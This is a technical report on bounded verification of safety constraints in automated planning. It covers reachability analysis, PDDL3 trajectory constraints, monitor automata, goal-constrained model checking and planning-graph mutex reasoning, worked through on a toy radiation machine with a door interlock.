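# Bounded verification of safety constraints in AI planning by reachability analysis

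## Planning problems, safety constraints and the bounded question

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying any of them out. A planner takes descriptions of a starting situation, the available actions and a goal, and returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, list space missions, search and rescue, and logistics among the fields that already use such systems. A plan can reach its goal and still cause a disaster on the way, and even a sound planner can produce such a plan if the actions are described incorrectly.

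Reachability analysis checks in advance whether a planner's actions can lead to a forbidden situation. It works out which situations the actions can produce, from the same description that the planner uses, and compares them with the forbidden ones. Bounded verification limits this comparison to sequences of at most a fixed number of steps, which makes the problem smaller, though it can still be large.

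### Facts, actions and trajectories

Most of the theory uses a notation that goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. (Planners today mostly read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which grew out of it.) Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gives a compact definition. There is a finite set of facts, each true or false at any moment. A state is the set of facts that are true; whatever is not in the set is false. An action *a* has preconditions, a list of facts that it adds and a list that it deletes. If its preconditions hold in state *s*, carrying it out produces the state

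*s′* = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) ∖ del(*a*)

and every fact that the action does not mention keeps its value. A planning task consists of the facts, an initial state, the actions and a goal, which is a condition on facts. The sequence of states that a sequence of actions produces from the initial state is its trajectory.

Bylander allows a sequence to include an action whose preconditions fail and treats that action as changing nothing, while most other authors rule such a sequence out. The same states can occur under both definitions, since an action that changes nothing produces no new state. The choice of definition does matter when judging a single plan, because a sequence containing such an action is legal under Bylander's definition but an execution error under the other.

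Five facts describe an imaginary radiation machine with a door: *shut* and *open* for the door, *off* and *on* for the beam, and *armed*. At the start, *shut* and *off* are true. There are five actions.

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-door | shut | open | shut |
| shut-door | open | shut | open |
| arm | off | armed | nothing |
| beam-start | shut, armed | on | off |
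| beam-stop | on | off | on |

Nobody should stand at an open door while the beam is running, so the forbidden states are those in which *open* and *on* are both true. The beam will not start unless the door is shut, but nothing stops the door from opening once the beam is on. The three actions arm, beam-start and open-door, in that order, therefore lead to a forbidden state. Giving open-door a second precondition, *off*, fixes this. This report calls the repaired machine the interlocked version and the original the faulty version.

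### The bounded question

A safety constraint is a requirement that no trajectory may violate. In the simplest case it requires every state to lie in an allowed set, or (which comes to the same thing) that no state satisfies an unsafe condition *u*; constraints on the order of events need some extra bookkeeping. For a horizon *k*, the bounded question is then:

Can a sequence of at most *k* actions, each applicable in the state where it is executed, lead from the initial state to a state satisfying *u*?

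Testing the last state of each sequence is enough, because an unsafe state reached partway through a sequence is also the last state of a shorter one. Equivalently, let *R*₀ contain only the initial state, and let each *R*ₜ₊₁ contain everything in *R*ₜ plus every state that one action can produce from a state in *R*ₜ. The question is then whether *R*ₖ contains an unsafe state.

For the faulty machine, these sets contain 1, 3, 5 and 6 states at horizons 0 to 3, and then stop growing. The sixth state is the unsafe one, so the correct answer is no at *k* = 2 and yes at *k* = 3. The answer at *k* = 2 therefore doesn't show that a third step would be safe. For the interlocked version, the sets contain 1, 3 and 5 states and then stay at 5, and none of these states is unsafe. The answer is no at every horizon because no action leads out of the five states. Checking up to some particular *k* would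 not justify that conclusion.

The bounded question is a planning problem whose goal is the unsafe condition, so an ordinary planner can search for a violation. Any plan it finds is a counterexample, a concrete sequence of actions that breaks the constraint. If it establishes that no plan of *k* steps or fewer exists, it has proved safety up to *k* steps. Shrinah and Eder describe earlier work by Albarghouthi and colleagues that translated a model of the system into a planning domain and gave a classical planner the negated safety property as its goal. Theoretical results on the difficulty of planning also apply to verification in this form, and most of them are discouraging.

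### Why listing the states fails

There are 2ⁿ ways to assign true or false to *n* facts. The radiation machine has 32 such assignments, of which the faulty version can reach 6. Most of the other 26 make no sense, such as those in which a door is both open and shut. A task with 100 facts has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, treat this exponential growth as a main obstacle for any method that works from an explicit list of states, and planning languages describe states by their features instead. The reachable states are a small fraction of the total in the radiation machine, but a panel of *n* independent switches can reach all 2ⁿ.

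Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so on standard assumptions no alternative to listing is fast on every task either. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes.

The proof that planning is PSPACE-complete has two parts. The first shows that planning can be solved with polynomially limited memory. A shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ actions, because a longer one would visit some state twice and the loop could be removed. To test whether state *A* can lead to state *B* within *N* steps, the algorithm tries every state as a halfway point and tests each half in the same way. Each level of the recursion halves *N*, so there are only about *n* levels, and the algorithm needs to remember only a few states at each. This takes very long but uses little memory. In the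 second part, Bylander encoded an arbitrary computation with polynomially limited memory as a planning task. Facts record the symbol in each memory cell, the position of the reading head and the internal state of the machine, and three actions reproduce each step of the computation. A planner that was fast on every task could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

Bylander also studied the problem with a horizon, which is to decide whether there is a solution of *k* actions or fewer, where *k* is part of the input. This version is also PSPACE-complete, because *k* can be set so high that it excludes nothing, and writing down a number as large as 2ⁿ takes only *n* + 1 binary digits. In their Basel lecture course *Planning and Optimization*, Helmert and Röger (2025) state the same result for plans under a cost limit. The bound helps when *k* is modest compared with the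 size of the task. A violating sequence is then short enough to write down and replay, which puts the search for one in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Ruling out a violation still takes a lot of work. A naive check of the radiation machine's five actions over 20 steps would go through 5²⁰ sequences, about 95 trillion.

Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects, and every action in both versions of the radiation machine is within that limit. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, study actions with one precondition and one effect, a case whose exact complexity is still unknown more than thirty years after Bylander's paper.

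Planning is easier when actions can add facts but never delete them. States can then only grow, and a shortest plan has no more actions than there are facts. If, in addition, no action requires a fact to be false, Bylander's results give a polynomial-time method. Hardly any real machine works this way (an open door can be shut again, for example), but an analysis can, up to a point, treat a machine as if it did. This idea underlies compact layered structures such as the planning graph in Blum and Furst's *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (1997).

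These are all worst-case results, and Bylander pointed to evidence that most tasks are tractable under certain assumptions about how they arise. That evidence is less useful for a verifier than for a planner, because a planner can abandon a hard instance and try something else, while a verifier that stops without an answer has established nothing.

### What an over-approximation can prove

Simplifying the model in this way yields an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If this set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, use this for an abstraction that groups all states that agree on chosen conditions. If no path in the abstract system leads to an unsafe state, the real system is also safe.

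An unsafe state in an over-approximation is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the machine can reach that state. Suppose an analyst tracks only that the door is always either open or closed and the beam either on or off. Eight assignments are then possible. They include all five reachable states of the interlocked machine and three that it can never reach, two of which have the door open and the beam on. The check therefore raises a false alarm about the interlocked machine. It raises the same alarm, correctly, about the faulty machine, so the set of eight cannot be used to distinguish the two.

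How often this happens depends on how loose the set is. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that bounds of this sort may be too coarse to certify or refute a property, and that in one representative method for checking whole trajectories the looseness grows with the number of steps. A proof of safety is as valid at step 50 as at step 5, but it may be much harder to obtain. Simulation, by contrast, visits only some of the reachable states, so any violation it finds is real, but finding none does not prove safety.

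### One plan, all plans for a goal, a domain model, a policy

"The planner is safe" can mean several things, and the radiation machine gets different verdicts depending on which one is meant.

The least demanding check replays a single plan from the initial state and examines each state along the way. In a deterministic model, this takes about as many steps as the plan has actions. Tools for this have existed for years, and the one on King's College London's page *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* also accepts plans with continuously changing quantities. Papers differ, however, in what they count as unsafe. The verifier in *SafeInferCom* (2026), a paper on robot task planning, labels a plan unsafe if it breaks an explicit safety constraint or contains an inapplicable action, and on the standard benchmarks most plans with this label are of the second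 kind. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) separates feasibility from safety. It calls a plan feasible if it can run and reaches the goal, and separately counts how often a dangerous action runs under its danger condition. In the paper's benchmark, one such occurrence makes the plan a safety failure. The distinction matters for the faulty machine because every action in arm, beam-start, open-door is applicable when its turn comes, so a checker that tests only preconditions will pass the sequence.

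Shrinah and Eder argue for verifying every plan that a planner could return for a given goal. They count a sequence as a valid counterexample only if it breaks the safety property, achieves the goal and contains no subsequence that would achieve the goal without the violation. In their microwave oven example, starting the oven straight away produces an error state, but a planner whose goal is to heat food would not return that sequence because it does not heat the food. The planner closes the door first. By the same standard, the faulty radiation machine is safe for the goal *on*, because the only plan without superfluous actions is arm, beam-start, and the door stays shut throughout. But if the machine is now running and the next goal is *open*, the shortest plan is open-door, which immediately breaks the constraint. Shrinah and Eder acknowledge that their result holds for one initial state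 and one goal, and that covering a set of goals means repeating the check for each.

Verifying the whole domain model leaves the goal open and covers every sequence of applicable actions, including those a planner would have no reason to choose. This check finds the faulty machine unsafe at *k* = 3. Shrinah and Eder object that such checks find violations no sound planner would produce, and that designers then restrict the model needlessly to remove them. The objection seems to hold if the planner alone operates the machine and its goals are known, because a violation outside every plan is then harmless. Such a violation is no longer harmless if a technician can also press the button that opens the door. Even verification of the whole model is not fully general, because in practice it needs a particular initial state and a fixed list of objects.

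A policy is a function that chooses an action in each state, whereas a plan fixes the whole sequence in advance. Vinzent and colleagues define a policy as safe if no unsafe state is reachable from any permitted start once every transition the policy would not take is deleted from the state space. A policy that arms the faulty machine and then repeatedly starts and stops the beam visits three states and is safe, although the model itself is unsafe. If the policy instead opened the door when the beam was on, it would be unsafe. Checking decisions one at a time is a different and easier task, and Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at each step and still end in a violation because small errors accumulate.

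If a domain model is safe up to *k* steps, every plan of at most *k* actions is safe, and every policy is safe for its first *k* steps, because the check has already covered their trajectories. A safe plan or policy does not show that the model is safe. As far as the model is accurate, users of the interlocked machine can therefore stop inspecting individual plans for this hazard, but users of the faulty machine must inspect each one.

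## Stating the constraint and deciding which violations count

The constraint on the radiation machine, that *open* and *on* must never be true together, can be checked in each state separately. Safety rules often depend on more than one state. For example, an operator may have to leave things no worse than before, or sound an alarm before starting a motor. A verifier has to turn such a rule into something that a search can test, and decide whether a violation counts if no planner would choose the actions that lead to it.

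### Dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, built rules of the first kind into a planner. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files. Their agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal and meets its constraints. They chose not to score outcomes by how harmful they are, because the agent might then have to compare every possible plan to find the best one.

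The stricter of their two constraints is dont-disturb(*C*), which forbids the agent to make *C* false. Let *W*₀ describe the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after the *j*-th action. A plan of *n* actions satisfies the constraint if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every way *θ* of filling in the variables of *C* with objects,

if *Cθ* is true in *W*₀, then *Cθ* is true in *W*ⱼ.

The agent therefore has to preserve only the parts of *C* that were satisfied when it began. If *C* requires certain files to be read-protected and one of them is already readable, the agent may leave that file readable. On a radiation machine that starts with the door shut and the beam off, dont-disturb(not both *open* and *on*) rules out the same trajectories as the ordinary constraint. If the agent takes over the machine with the door open and the beam running, dont-disturb rules out no trajectories, and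 the agent could shut the door and open it again with the beam still on.

Weld and Etzioni accepted this weakness so that the constraints would be consistent with each other. When rules have the form "*C* must hold", someone has to check whether they can all hold together, and no algorithm can always decide that in first-order logic. Dont-disturb constraints never conflict, because a plan with no actions satisfies all of them.

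To enforce them, the planner runs a test each time it considers a new action. For each effect of the action and each constraint, it works out the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. The effect *open* of open-door breaks the radiation machine's constraint if *on* is true. If the planner finds such a condition, it has four options:

- **Disavow:** accept the action if its effect was already true at the start.
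- **Confront:** if the effect occurs only when some condition *S* holds, accept the action and add "not *S*" as a subgoal for the moment of execution.
- **Evade:** accept the action and make sure that the rest of the dangerous combination is false afterwards.
- **Refuse:** reject the action and look for another way to the goal.

For open-door, evasion requires the beam to be off once the door is open. Opening the door does not affect the beam, so the beam must already be off. The planner thus derives the extra precondition of the interlocked version by itself. In the disk example, the planner can evade the violation by copying the file to tape before deleting it.

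Taken literally, disavowal permits too much when a constraint concerns a combination of facts. Suppose the faulty machine starts with the door open and the beam off. The plan shut-door, arm, beam-start, open-door ends in the forbidden state, but *open* was true at the start, so the rule allows the last action. Disavowal is sound for constraints on a single fact, such as the existence of a file.

The test itself is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that its impact on the search as a whole is harder to predict, because refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, but the planner may have to look much deeper for a safe plan, or may never halt.

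Weld and Etzioni's weaker constraint, restore(*C*), applies only at the end of the plan, and the goal overrides it. An agent under restore(*shut*) may open the door but must shut it before finishing, unless the goal is to have it open. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up goals and drops any that it can't achieve. It can therefore choose an action that leaves a permanent mess when another action would have left none. Weld and Etzioni did not meet this problem in the cases they examined, which they attribute partly to most actions there being reversible. They also assume that the agent knows the initial state completely and is the only cause of change, which excludes a technician with access to the door.

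### Constraints on whole trajectories

Dont-disturb compares each state with the first one, so it cannot require one event to come before another. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) added such constraints to the planning language PDDL for the fifth International Planning Competition. Each is a condition on the whole trajectory *S*₀, …, *S*ₙ of a finished plan. Four of them matter most here.

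| Constraint | When a trajectory satisfies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always *φ* | *φ* is true in every state | never *open* and *on* together |
| sometime-before *φ* *ψ* | if *φ* is true in *S*ᵢ, then *ψ* is true in some *S*ⱼ with *j* < *i* | *armed* before *on* |
| at-most-once *φ* | the states where *φ* is true form at most one unbroken run | the beam runs only once |
| within *t* *φ* | *φ* is true in some state no later than time *t* | the beam is on by step 5 |

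A few of the definitions are easy to misread. In sometime-before, the later event is written first, and "before" is strict, so two events that first occur in the same state break the constraint. At-most-once counts unbroken runs of states, so the beam can stay on for ten steps but cannot restart. The initial state counts for within, so "within 5 *off*" is true of every plan for the radiation machine. If a plan has no clock times, the deadline counts what PDDL calls happenings, and actions at the same moment make up one happening. A deadline of 5 may therefore allow more than five actions, unlike a horizon of *k* = 5 that counts single actions.

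PDDL3 also has soft constraints, called preferences. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) attaches a penalty to each, so a plan that violates one gets a worse score but is still valid. A safety rule therefore has to be a hard constraint. It can go in the file that defines the actions, so that it applies to every task in that domain. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses hard constraints written in PDDL3 to train language models.

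For a bounded check, it matters whether a broken constraint can still be repaired. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) separates constraints on this basis. Once a sequence of actions has broken always, at-most-once or sometime-before, no later action can repair it. A requirement that something happen at some point, or happen after something else, can still be met until the plan ends. A deadline constraint can still be met only until the deadline. For example, a three-step plan that never starts the beam fails "within 5 *on*", although two more steps might have met it. A search for a forbidden state can catch final failures directly, but to catch the others, the model must also represent the deadline or the end of the plan.

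### An order rule as a reachable fact

Suppose the faulty machine gets a warning light, represented by a new fact *lit* that is false at the start. The action lamp-on adds *lit*, and lamp-off requires it and deletes it. The rule is that the warning light must have been on before the beam starts, written in PDDL3 as sometime-before *on* *lit*.

An unsafe condition on the machine's own facts cannot capture this rule, because those facts don't record which actions led to the current state. The sequence arm, beam-start breaks the rule and the sequence lamp-on, lamp-off, arm, beam-start obeys it, but both end in the state {*shut*, *armed*, *on*}.

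A monitor automaton supplies the missing history. It has a small number of states of its own and moves between them as the machine's trajectory unfolds. For this rule it needs three, *waiting*, *warned* and *violated*, and it works as follows:

1. The monitor starts in *waiting*, because the light and the beam are both off.
2. If the beam is on in the next machine state, the monitor moves from *waiting* to *violated*.
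3. If the light is on and the beam off, it moves from *waiting* to *warned*. If both are off, it stays where it is.
4. It never leaves *warned* or *violated*.

The next step is to put the monitor into the planning task. Its three states become three new facts, with *waiting* true initially. Only two actions can turn on the light or the beam, so only these two need changing. Lamp-on gets a conditional effect: if *waiting* is true, add *warned* and delete *waiting*. Beam-start gets another: if *waiting* is true, add *violated* and delete *waiting*. (Plain STRIPS has no conditional effects, so there each of the two actions would need a separate copy for each state of the monitor.)

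The two sequences now end in different states. After arm, beam-start, the fact *violated* is true, while after the longer sequence *warned* is true instead. The unsafe condition is now just the fact *violated*, and the bounded question has the same form as before. The answer is no at *k* = 1 and yes at *k* = 2. But the state space is larger, because the light doubles the faulty machine's reachable states from 6 to 12 and the monitor doubles them again to 24.

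The formal rule may be weaker than what the designer intended. Once the light has been on for one step, the monitor stays in *warned*, so the beam can start the next day with the light off and still satisfy the rule. If every start needs a fresh warning, beam-stop must also return the monitor from *warned* to *waiting* when the light is off. If the light must stay on while the beam runs, an always constraint is enough and no monitor is needed. The English sentence could mean any of these, and a checker verifies only the version the engineer wrote down.

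Software can carry out this construction automatically. The compiler that Bonassi and colleagues built, TCORE, relies on an operation called regression, which works out what must be true before an action for a formula to be true after it. For a single fact *f* and an action without conditional effects, the rule is simple: either the action adds *f*, or *f* is already true and the action does not delete it. Regressing *on* through beam-start gives "true", since the action always turns the beam on. Writing *R*(*φ*, *a*) for the regression of *φ* through action *a*, the action breaks sometime-before *φ* *ψ* exactly when

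*R*(*φ*, *a*) ∧ ¬seen(*ψ*)

holds beforehand, where seen(*ψ*) is one extra fact that records whether *ψ* has ever been true. For beam-start and the warning light, the condition reduces to ¬seen(*lit*).

Rules that nest one temporal condition inside another need a more general method. *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) translates temporal logic formulas into automata and adds these to the task. In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows exponentially with the length of the formula. A list of *n* things that must each happen at some point is enough to cause this growth, because the automaton has to record which have happened. Baier and McIlraith found that for the goals people naturally write, the number of states was generally about the size of the formula. Their logic applies to finite plans, so a safety rule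 such as "whenever the beam is on, it is off in the next state" fails if the plan ends with the beam on, because there is no next state.

Of 416 planning tasks with constraints, 311 were solved using TCORE, 235 using Baier and McIlraith's translation, and 228 by the best planner that handled the constraints directly. TCORE did badly in one domain, with 22 of 98 tasks solved against 58, because it first writes out a separate copy of every action for every combination of objects. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) avoids that step, and its compiled tasks are smaller by orders of magnitude. Deadlines also require tracking elapsed time, which *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3 via Compilation to Numeric Planning* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2024) handles by translating the task into one with numeric variables.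 All these compilers serve planners that look for one plan that satisfies the constraints. A smaller model ought to help a verifier too, but a verifier has to prove that no violation exists, so the compilers might rank differently for verification.

### Enforcing a constraint and querying it

TCORE enforces constraints of the irreparable kind. It finds the condition under which an action would break the constraint and adds the negation of that condition to the action's preconditions. Beam-start then has seen(*lit*) as a precondition, so no plan for the compiled task can start the beam without a warning. Weld and Etzioni's planner also rejects unsafe plans while building them.

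A query leaves the conditions for applying each action unchanged. The monitor only records what happens, and the search looks for a sequence of actions that makes *violated* true. Queries are easy to confuse with enforcement because the compiled tasks look much alike. Searching the enforced task for a violation will always find nothing, but this shows only that the compiler enforced the constraint correctly. The real machine may still allow the violation, for example if its start button works in the dark.

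An extra precondition that enforces a safety constraint belongs in the model under verification only if something physical enforces it, such as a relay that disables the start button while the warning is missing. Gerevini and Long describe safety conditions in PDDL3 as rules that every valid plan must respect even though they are not physical limitations. By that description, a query about what the machine can do should run on the model without those rules. If the query finds a violation, the designer can change the machine or constrain the planner. Constraining the planner prevents violations only in the planner's own plans, and it may leave no valid plan.

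### Violations on the way to a goal

Engineers have run queries of this kind on planning models for decades, often for spacecraft. They use model checkers, programs that search a model exhaustively for violations of a temporal property. Shrinah and Eder cite work by Penix and colleagues (1998) and Khatib and colleagues (2000), along with tests of the agents that controlled the Deep Space 1 and Earth Orbiter 1 missions.

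Shrinah and Eder look most closely at a check that Smith and colleagues published in 2005. The planner had to schedule five data-producing activities, with a buffer that held four blocks of data and only two activities that could empty it. Smith and colleagues used the model checker Spin to find out whether the model allowed plans that would waste resources and miss the science goals. Spin returned a schedule that placed both emptying activities first, when the buffer was already empty. Four data-producing activities then filled the buffer, leaving no room for the fifth. Shrinah and Eder object that a sound planner would never return this schedule, because it misses the goal.

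Their remedy is to put the goal into the query. Let *p* be the safety property and *g* the goal, and let F mean "at some point". The model checker tries to prove

¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*),

so that it can report a sequence only if the sequence breaks the property and also reaches the goal. In the microwave example, *p* says that there is no error and *g* that the food is hot, so the formula excludes the sequence that starts the oven straight away.

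The formula alone would still count a violation that occurs after the goal is reached. Shrinah and Eder therefore add "not *g*" to the preconditions of every action, which stops the model as soon as it reaches the goal. Their alternative method uses a planner instead of a model checker. They write the negated property as a PDDL3 constraint and convert it into a monitor. The planner must then reach the goal with the monitor in an accepting state.

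Shrinah and Eder tried this on a cave-diving domain from the 2014 planning competition. A diver carries up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim between locations and one for each photograph. He can leave the water only at the entrance. The safety property is that he must not drown, and he drowns if he is underwater anywhere but the entrance with no full tank in hand or within reach. The goal is for him to photograph the first location and leave the water. They ran four checks with Spin, and all but the third with the planner MIPS-XXL as well.

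| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety property alone | The diver enters with one tank, swims to the first location and drowns |
| Property and photograph, without the return | He enters with two tanks, takes the photograph and drowns |
| Property and full goal, without stopping at the goal | He completes the mission on three of four tanks, dives again and drowns |
| Property and full goal, stopping at the goal | Neither tool finds a violation after an exhaustive search |

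Shrinah and Eder conclude that the model is safe for this property and goal, and that the first three results are distractions. But the fourth result would be hard to avoid. The model has only one diver, and a drowned diver cannot swim back, so no sequence can contain both the drowning and the return. The goal therefore rules out the accident, whatever the other rules about tanks. The check will also pass for any other accident that leaves an agent unable to finish its task, because a planner that completes its plans will avoid it.

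I would not throw away the second result either.

It shows that the diver's safety depends on whoever writes the goal remembering to include his return, because the actions themselves do not keep him alive.

Shrinah and Eder also counted the states that each tool evaluated, to measure the extra work of adding the goal. Their first model had four variables ranging from 0 to 31, which gives about a million combinations. The goal was for one variable to reach 14, and the error was a value of the same variable, which they varied from 1 to 31. When the error came before the goal, the goal-constrained search evaluated more states than the ordinary one because it had to continue from the error to the goal. When the error lay beyond the goal, the goal-constrained search evaluated the maximum number of states to establish that no valid counterexample existed.

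The second model had five variables ranging from 0 to 15 and no error. Spin evaluated fewer states with the goal than without it because it could stop at the goal, but the difference shrank as the goal moved further away. MIPS-XXL evaluated more states with the goal once the goal was more than three steps deep, because the monitor had made the model larger. Adding a goal therefore doesn't reliably reduce the work of verification. These were artificial models of independent counters, and real domains could behave differently.

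### Detours, interruptions and new goals

Shrinah and Eder limit their result to planners that return no superfluous actions. A planner that minimises the number of actions qualifies, but one that returns the first plan it finds may not. Their formula does not quite match this limit. Suppose the goal is to have the faulty radiation machine armed, with the beam off and the door open. The plan "arm, open-door" achieves this. The plan "arm, beam-start, open-door, beam-stop" does too, but it passes through the forbidden state. The check reports this second plan because it reaches the goal only at its last step, even though Shrinah and Eder's definition rules it out for its superfluous actions.

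The mismatch makes the verification conservative. A pass also covers wasteful plans, provided they end when they first reach the goal. After a failure, the engineer still has to check whether the planner in use could produce the detour.

A plan that visits only safe states satisfies a constraint on single states even if it is interrupted. However, an interruption can violate a rule that the beam must be turned off after it has been on. The plan "arm, beam-start, beam-stop" obeys that rule, but an agent that abandons the plan after beam-start leaves the beam running.

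Replanning is a more serious difficulty. By Shrinah and Eder's definition, the faulty machine is safe from its initial state for the goal *on* and for the goal *open*, but it is not safe for *open* once the beam is running. Checking every goal from the initial state is therefore not enough, even if there are as few goals as Shrinah and Eder expect. The check also has to cover every state in which planning might restart, including states partway through an abandoned plan.

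If the goals are unrestricted, the goal constraint excludes nothing, because any action that changes the state is a shortest plan for the goal of reaching exactly the state it produces. An agent given a suitable series of such goals can follow any trajectory in the model, so the unconstrained query is the right one. Shrinah and Eder's argument is strongest for a planner that has a few fixed goals, always starts from known states and completes every plan it starts.

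This matters for the spacecraft schedule. A planner that completes the whole schedule before running any of it would discard the schedule that Spin found. A system that starts the first activities while still planning the rest could use up both chances to empty the buffer before finding that the fifth activity no longer fits.

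## Building a planning graph and reading a safety verdict from it

A query about a whole model must cover every sequence of applicable actions, and there are far too many to replay one at a time. A planning graph covers all sequences of up to *t* steps together by recording which facts might be true after *t* steps. Blum and Furst developed it for the planner Graphplan, which builds the graph and then searches it backwards from the goal for a plan. A verifier can use the unsafe condition as the goal. In favourable cases, the graph then proves the model safe without a search.

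### Building the layers

The graph has alternating layers of facts and actions. Fact layer 0 is the initial state. Action layer *t* holds the actions that might be possible as step *t*, and fact layer *t* holds the facts that might be true after that step. (Blum and Furst start counting at 1, so their fact layers have numbers one higher.)

An action enters action layer *t* if fact layer *t* − 1 contains all its preconditions and no two of them are mutex (mutually exclusive) there. Two facts are mutex at a layer if the construction has established that they cannot both be true at that point. Each fact in layer *t* − 1 also gets a no-op, a dummy action that represents leaving the fact alone. The no-op needs the fact, adds the same fact and deletes nothing. Fact layer *t* then consists of everything that the actions in action layer *t* add, including the no-ops.

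Deleted facts stay in the layer. Open-door deletes *shut*, but a different sequence of actions could leave the door shut, so fact layer 1 of the radiation machine contains both *shut* and *open*. Kambhampati (2011), in *Planning Graph as a (Dynamic) CSP*, describes a fact layer as roughly the union of all the states that can occur at that depth. The mutexes give partial information about which of these facts can hold together in a real state.

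*A Tutorial on Planning Graph–Based Reachability Heuristics*, by Bryce and Kambhampati, uses the running example of a Mars rover at a location called alpha. The rover can take a soil sample there or drive to a location called beta. Fact layer 1 contains both "has the soil sample" and "is at beta", with a mutex between them because one step cannot achieve both. At layer 2 the mutex is gone, because the rover can take the sample first and then drive.

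Mutexes between facts come from mutexes between actions. Two actions in the same layer are mutex if one deletes something the other needs or adds, which Blum and Furst call interference. For example, open-door and beam-start interfere because open-door deletes *shut* and beam-start needs it. Two actions are also mutex if a precondition of one is mutex with a precondition of the other in the preceding fact layer. This is called competing needs. Once *shut* and *open* are mutex, beam-start has competing needs with any action that requires an open door.

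Two facts are mutex if every action that adds one, including no-ops, is mutex with every action that adds the other. A single compatible pair of these actions therefore removes the mutex.

In pseudocode, with *F* for facts, *X* for mutex pairs of facts, *A* for actions and *M* for mutex pairs of actions, the construction up to horizon *k* is:

```
F[0] = initial state
X[0] = no pairs

for t = 1 to k:
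    A[t] = all actions, and all no-ops, whose preconditions
           lie in F[t-1] with no pair of them in X[t-1]

    M[t] = all pairs of different actions a, b in A[t] where
             a deletes something that b needs or adds, or
             b deletes something that a needs or adds, or
             a needs some p and b needs some q with {p, q} in X[t-1]

    F[t] = all facts that some action in A[t] adds

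    X[t] = all pairs of different facts p, q in F[t] where,
           for every a in A[t] that adds p
           and every b in A[t] that adds q,
           the pair {a, b} is in M[t]

    if F[t] = F[t-1] and X[t] = X[t-1]:
        stop, because the graph has levelled off
```

*M* never pairs an action with itself, so two facts that the same action adds are always compatible. An implementation that overlooks this case can mark such facts as mutex and then certify an unsafe machine.

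### The faulty machine by hand

The faulty machine starts with *shut* and *off*. Applying the rules gives these fact layers:

| Fact layer | Facts | Mutex pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | shut, off | none |
| 1 | shut, off, open, armed | shut/open |
| 2 | shut, off, open, armed, on | shut/open, off/on, open/on |
| 3 | the same five | shut/open, off/on |
| 4 | the same five | shut/open, off/on |

In the initial state only open-door and arm are applicable, and they add *open* and *armed*. Only the no-op for *shut* adds *shut*, and only open-door adds *open*. These two actions interfere because open-door deletes *shut*, so *shut* and *open* are mutex at layer 1. All other pairs of facts are compatible.

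Beam-start needs *shut* and *armed*, which are compatible at layer 1, so it enters action layer 2. There it adds *on* and deletes *off*, so it interferes with the no-op for *off*. That no-op is the only action that can add *off* in this layer, so *off* and *on* are mutex.

The remaining pair, *open* and *on*, is the one in the safety constraint. Only beam-start adds *on*, while *open* can come from open-door or from its own no-op. Open-door interferes with beam-start. The no-op and beam-start have competing needs, because the no-op requires *open* and beam-start requires *shut*. Since beam-start can't be combined with either action, *open* and *on* are mutex at layer 2.

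At layer 3, a no-op can also supply *on*, because a beam that is already running can keep running. This no-op needs only *on*, and open-door needs only *shut*. *On* and *shut* are compatible at layer 2 (both are true after arm and beam-start), and the two actions do not interfere, so *open* and *on* are no longer mutex at layer 3.

### What the layers prove

The verdict relies on one property of the graph. If a sequence of *t* actions leads to a state *s*, then fact layer *t* contains every fact in *s*, and no two facts in *s* are mutex in that layer.

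The proof is by induction. Layer 0 is the initial state and has no mutexes, so the property holds for the empty sequence. Suppose it holds for a state *s* at layer *t*, and an applicable action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*.

1. The preconditions of *a* are all true in *s*, so they appear in layer *t* with no mutex among them, and *a* enters action layer *t* + 1.
2. Each fact in *s′* either comes from *a* or was already true in *s* and survived. In the second case its no-op adds it, so layer *t* + 1 contains all of *s′*.
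3. If *a* adds two facts of *s′*, they are compatible.
4. If *a* adds one fact and another survived, then *a* did not delete the survivor, so *a* does not interfere with the survivor's no-op. All their preconditions were true together in *s*, so they have no competing needs either, and the two facts are compatible.
5. If both facts survived, their no-ops delete nothing and need only facts that were true together in *s*. These facts are compatible too.

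An unsafe condition may require several facts to be true together. If any of these facts is missing from fact layer *t*, or any two are mutex there, no sequence of *t* actions can produce an unsafe state.

The same verdict covers every shorter sequence, because facts and compatible pairs of facts persist once they appear. No-ops carry every fact forward, so a fact missing from layer *t* was also missing from all earlier layers. The lecture slides *Planning-Graph Techniques* prove that two facts compatible at one layer stay compatible from then on, because their no-ops are compatible in the next action layer. Two facts that are mutex at layer *t* were therefore mutex at every earlier layer that contained them both.

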